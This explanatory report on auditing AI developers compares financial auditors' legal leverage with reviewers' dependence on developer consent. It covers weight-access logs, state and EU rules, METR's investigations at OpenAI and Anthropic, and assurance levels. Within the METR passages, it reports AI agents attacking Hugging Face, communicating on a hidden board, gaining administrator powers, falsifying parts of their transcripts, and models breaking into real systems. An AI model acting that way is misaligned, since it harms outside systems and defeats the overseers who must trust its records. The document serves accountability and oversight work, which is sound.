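The wording of the conclusion depends on what each step could not rule out. For the invented engagement, the steps compare as follows:

| Step | Evidence | Fault it can detect | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the list of locations | Bills, deployment records and searches | A copy missing from the list | Copies on portable drives or other companies' computers |
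| Check that logging was on | History of settings and daily row counts | Days without logging | Who read the test copy from August 1 to 23 |
| Watch the exports | Queries, settings and full counts | Filters, wrong dates and lost rows | Events that no system recorded |
| Compare with independent records | Network transfers and key requests | Reads or copies missing from the log | Small transfers, and reads with a key the server already held |
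| Test the controls | Lists of administrators and changes to settings | People who could alter the log | Administrators who worked together to hide something |
| Link programs to people | Job schedules and agents' task records | A service account used outside its job | Who started the agent's task on September 9 |
| Follow up exceptions | Approvals with their original dates, and other logs | Access without approval | Someone using an approved person's password |

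The reviewer could then write the conclusion on the left. The one on the right goes further than the evidence allows. Both are invented.

| Justified conclusion | Overclaim |
|---|---|
| "We identified 16 locations that held the weights of Model A between July 1 and September 30. Logging was on for all 92 days at 15 of them and for 69 days at the other, a test machine. Every read or copy we found in those logs came from an account with approval at the time. For one complete read by an AI agent on September 9, the developer could not show who started the task. We do not know who read the test copy from August 1 to 23, and we cannot rule out copies at locations we did not find." | "Independent testing confirmed that only approved people and programs accessed the weights of Model A from July to September." |

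The overclaim is almost the same as the developer's original claim, so a reviewer could easily repeat it. It covers the 23 unlogged days, which were not tested, and assumes that the 16 known locations are the only ones. It also refers to approved people, whereas the logs identify accounts. If an unapproved colleague used an engineer's password, the overclaim would be false, but the statement about accounts would still be true.

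The developer might ask for a shorter version of the justified conclusion. A fair one would be: "We found no unapproved account in the available logs, which covered 15 of 16 known locations in full and the other for 69 of 92 days." This version leaves out the agent's task, so anyone who publishes it should also publish the full text.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The invented engagement uses some outside records, but the developer's staff ran the exports and supplied the settings history. The reviewer should therefore not suggest that the work ruled out deception by the developer's leaders.

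Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings state the assumptions behind them and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. In the invented example, the main assumption is that the reviewer found all the copies of the weights. If in November an engineer discovered a 17th copy that had existed since the summer, the reviewer should tell everyone who received the conclusion, then find out whether that copy had a log.

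## What auditors can demand and what reviewers of AI developers can demand

The tests described so far work only if the company hands over its records. An auditor of a listed US company can't seize them, but auditing standards and securities law give the company strong reasons not to withhold them. In late 2026, a reviewer of an AI developer depends mostly on the developer's consent.

### What stands behind a financial auditor's request

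Suppose a listed company's executives don't want to show their auditor a log of changes to the accounting records, because it reveals that someone backdated several sales. They could refuse to hand over the log, hand it over with rows missing, or claim that it doesn't exist.

AS 2805, the PCAOB's standard on management representations, requires the auditor to get a letter signed by the company's leaders, normally including the chief executive and the chief financial officer. In it they state, among other things, that they have made all financial records and related data available. The letter doesn't replace testing, but executives who have held back the access log would have to sign a false statement. If they refuse to sign, the auditor can't give a clean opinion.

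Lying to the auditor can also break the law. The SEC's Rule 13b2-2 forbids a listed company's directors and officers from making materially misleading statements to its auditor, including by omission. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the SEC widened the rule to also forbid directors, officers and anyone acting under their direction from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor. An IT employee who deletes rows from a log on the finance director's orders could therefore break the rule too. The SEC can seek fines and bar people from running listed companies, and a willful violation can be a crime.

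If the executives refuse openly, they avoid lying, but the company may not get a clean audit opinion. When the missing evidence matters enough, the auditor can qualify the opinion, which means accepting the accounts except for the part it could not check. In more serious cases, the auditor disclaims an opinion, which means giving none. The SEC generally does not accept annual accounts that get either result because of missing evidence. Without acceptable accounts, the company can't file a proper annual report and may endanger its loans and stock exchange listing.

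The auditor can also resign. A listed company has to announce the resignation within four business days, disclose recent disagreements, and ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. If the auditor had said to the company that it could no longer rely on managers' statements, the company has to disclose that too. Executives therefore can't easily keep a dispute over the log private by changing auditors.

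These threats matter only if the auditor is willing to use them. US independence rules forbid auditors to own shares in a client, to charge a fee that depends on the result, or to keep the books they audit. The lead partner has to rotate off after five years, and a committee of the board, rather than the chief executive, hires the auditor. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. An auditor who accepted a weak excuse for the missing log might have to explain to inspectors why the audit files contain no test of that log.

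This system can fail because the auditor may not know that a log exists, and a firm that earns large fees from a client has a reason to accept its excuses. In theory, British auditors have a stronger position because the Companies Act 2006 gives them a right of access to a company's books at all times. Anyone in the company who knowingly or recklessly misleads them can go to prison for up to two years.

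A SOC 2 auditor has only some of this leverage. The AICPA's standards also call for written representations, and the auditor can qualify the opinion, disclaim it or withdraw from the engagement. But Rule 13b2-2 concerns financial statements and documents filed with the SEC, so it would not normally cover a false access log given to a SOC 2 auditor. The company doesn't have to announce the auditor's withdrawal either. It could end the examination and hire another firm, and its customers might notice only that the report was late.

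### What SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act binds the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

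| | Security of weights | Truthful statements | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer publishes and follows a framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework | The developer describes its use of third parties but need not hire any |
| RAISE Act | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 |
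| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Adequate cybersecurity by law, with detailed measures in the code | Fines for giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Independent outside evaluations of models, with exceptions |

None of the three gives a reviewer hired by the developer a right to see logs.

SB 53 does not set a standard of protection for weights or require an access log. Developers can choose whether to promise a log in their frameworks, but they have to keep the promise if they make it. Unauthorized access to model weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report stolen weights that the thief had not yet used. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement.

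The ban on false statements is more useful. Suppose the invented developer publicly presents its log as proof that no outsider obtained a dangerous model, while its executives know about the contractor's copy. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the statement concerned the developer's management of catastrophic risk. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it might also cover a lie to a reviewer. But it does not require the developer to answer the reviewer's questions, so the developer could refuse to hand over anything without violating it.

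The EU code is more specific about records. Signatories agree to keep a registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and to monitor access to those devices. The registry and access logs would together give a reviewer most of what the steps in the previous section require. Signatories also agree to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. However, the outside evaluators that the code provides for test how a model behaves, and developers need not give them the registry or the logs. A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searches and finds none who are qualified.

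The European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, which could probably include a weight-access log. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. An expert working for the Commission would therefore be closer to a financial auditor's position than a reviewer invited by the developer.

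Outside these laws, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such a pledge leaves each company and its reviewer to set the terms of access.

### METR at OpenAI, August 2026

Two investigations by METR show what such terms can look like. In both, METR had to rely on evidence the developer supplied, though neither concerned a weight-access log.

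In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or a later break-in to its systems.

OpenAI supplied transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of a message board they had used to communicate. Nine of its researchers also answered questions in some depth. OpenAI found the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the attack. This was a poor population for counting the agents that took part, because it left out any agent whose transcript lacked those signs. After the investigators pointed out limits on completeness, OpenAI invited them back and supplied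 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the board.

The investigators then tested the larger set much as a financial auditor would. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, they concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small pieces missing, so the investigators estimated that they held a bit over 90% of the activity.

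The investigators could look for missing transcripts by starting from the board, but both records came from OpenAI, and this test can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through that system. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they knew but did not check it carefully.

They also could not rule out that someone or something had altered the records. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator powers that probably let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues thought a material change was unlikely. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence against this. However, agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The agents under investigation were also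 potential log administrators, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. It also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained one of the models. The investigators stated that, apart from what they had flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

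Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. An auditor of a listed company faces this pressure less directly, because the company has to have an auditor every year, even if last year's auditor embarrassed it, whereas no law obliged OpenAI to invite anyone.

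### METR at Anthropic, October 2026

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose. METR reviewed the August 2026 report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers say they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). For an earlier review in March, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

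Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. The public version of Anthropic's own report did have redactions, and some of the withheld examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reviewers who have only a company's report can look for weak arguments and missing topics, but they can't count the events behind its figures or find an incident that the company left out.

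This matters for weights because the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the section METR reviewed has a passage on model weight security. METR could judge whether Anthropic's description made sense, but it would have needed the logs and the records to compare them with to find out whether only approved people had copied the weights.

By the time the October review appeared, Anthropic had announced different terms for later work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR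 may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

These terms gave METR more evidence, but the public still could not see much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR openly disagreed with the company, saying it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

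Preparing evidence for an outsider can reveal what a company's own search missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed in August, while assembling material for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

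Anthropic had meant to search every test in which a model might have reached the internet, but the population it searched was missing some transcripts, and nobody had noticed. There is no sign that anyone hid them, and the company disclosed the mistake itself.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold a developer to account, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SE Gyges wrote the essay in September, before Anthropic announced that it had given up its veto. That change answers part of the complaint, but the point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks, but a bank has no right to remove those inspectors.

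### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rate audits of AI developers by how much the auditors take on trust. They recommend level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

The table summarizes each level's assumptions and the access it needs. The last column is an illustration for the invented log and is not part of their proposal.

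| Level | Assumption about the company's honesty | Access | What the reviewer of the invented log might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Enough to assess mainly one system | Read the exported log and question staff |
| 2 | The auditor relies less on the company's statements | More non-public information, covering the company as a whole | Watch the export and examine the history of logging settings |
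| 3 | The auditor takes little for granted but can't fully rule out deception | Deeper than level 2, with methods that still need development | Obtain most comparison records directly from outsiders, without notice |
| 4 | The auditor assumes that the company may be lying | Enough to rule out significant deception | Use records that nobody at the developer can alter or turn off |

METR's October review relied almost entirely on the company's own account, so it was closer to level 1 than level 2. METR's access since then looks closer to level 2.

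No level of access would be enough on its own to establish whether the weight-access log is complete and accurate. Six researchers with employees' laptops might be able to read the log, but they would still have to check whether their accounts can see every row. They would also need records from outside the developer, which its internal tools can't supply.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see governance records, training processes and how computing power is allocated, as far as the assurance level requires. They also propose a body modeled on the PCAOB to inspect the auditors and, if necessary, revoke their accreditation. This body would fill one of the largest gaps in current arrangements, because nobody inspects METR's working papers the way the PCAOB inspects an accounting firm's.

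### An internal audit function

A developer could also employ internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to a committee of the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but gives newly listed companies a year to set one up. Signatories to the EU code are expected to make someone responsible for internal assurance about risk management, and the code's example is a head of internal audit.

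The best argument for auditing weight access internally is speed. If logging stopped on one of the invented developer's servers on August 11, an internal auditor who compared row counts every morning could notice on August 12, while staff still remembered what happened and other records still existed. An outside reviewer who arrived in October could only report that the rows were missing.

Internal auditors can also look at sensitive records without taking them out of the company, and they learn which teams tend to make extra copies. They should be able to read but not change the full log, the history of its settings and the list of storage locations, because being able to change them would make the auditors log administrators. If a request is refused, they need the right to go straight to the board committee. An engineer who knows of an unlogged copy could report it to an internal auditor,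 who does not work for the engineer's manager.

Internal auditors are vulnerable to pressure because the company pays their salaries and can end their careers. An executive who wanted to hide a theft could cut their budget or leave a server off the list of servers they check. Financial auditors may use internal auditors' work after assessing their competence and objectivity, but remain responsible for the audit opinion. An outside reviewer of an AI developer could treat internal auditors the same way, for example by repeating some of their daily counts and asking which records they had requested but not received.

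### Secrecy, cost, skills and payment

Developers have good reason not to hand out access logs. A log shows who can copy the weights and which servers hold them, so a thief could use it to choose whom to bribe or what to attack. Anthropic similarly says it does not publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets.

This is a strong argument against publishing the log but a much weaker one against showing it to a reviewer, since financial auditors routinely see companies' secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. A reviewer of the invented log could run the matching program on the developer's own computers and leave with only the results and a hash of the file. The developer could replace names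 with codes, as long as each person has the same code in the log and in the approval records.

One drawback of these precautions is that if the reviewer leaves the log behind, nobody else can repeat the work unless the developer keeps the file. The reviewer should therefore state in the conclusion who holds the evidence and for how long.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. The investigation at OpenAI had up to three people on site for six days and used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which the investigators needed because the transcripts were so long. An access log is far easier to analyze, since a program can match 50,000 short rows in minutes. Most of the expense would come from finding copies of the weights and repairing poor records, which a developer that takes security seriously should be doing anyway. The expense could be a real burden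 for a small developer, which may only be able to afford a test of a narrower claim about fewer servers.

Qualified people are harder to find than money. The work requires knowing why a population matters and being able to read a database query and a cloud provider's permission settings, and few people can do both. Brundage and colleagues propose that organizations combine their staff, which would suit this task because an accountant could trace records while a security engineer looked for unlisted copies. Neither would need to be an expert on how AI models behave, so accounting and security firms could supply people whom METR doesn't have.

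AI tools can do some of the reading, but somebody has to check their work. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of their analysis to AI agents and found errors that they had overlooked for some time, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. For matching the rows of a log, a simple program with fixed rules is safer than an agent. METR expects that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

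Companies pay their own auditors, a problem that accountants have never solved. People fear it leads to misconduct like that alleged over SOC 2 reports. METR avoids the problem by taking no payment for these assessments, although it accepts free use of developers' models. But an unpaid reviewer can still depend on the company, as METR depends on developers to keep inviting it in.

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The PCAOB is one model. US law requires listed companies and securities brokers to pay the fees that fund it, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't stop paying. A similar levy on AI developers could fund reviewers whom a public body assigns.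 That would protect the reviewers' income, but they would still need a legal right to the logs, because a developer could otherwise pay the levy and refuse to open its records.
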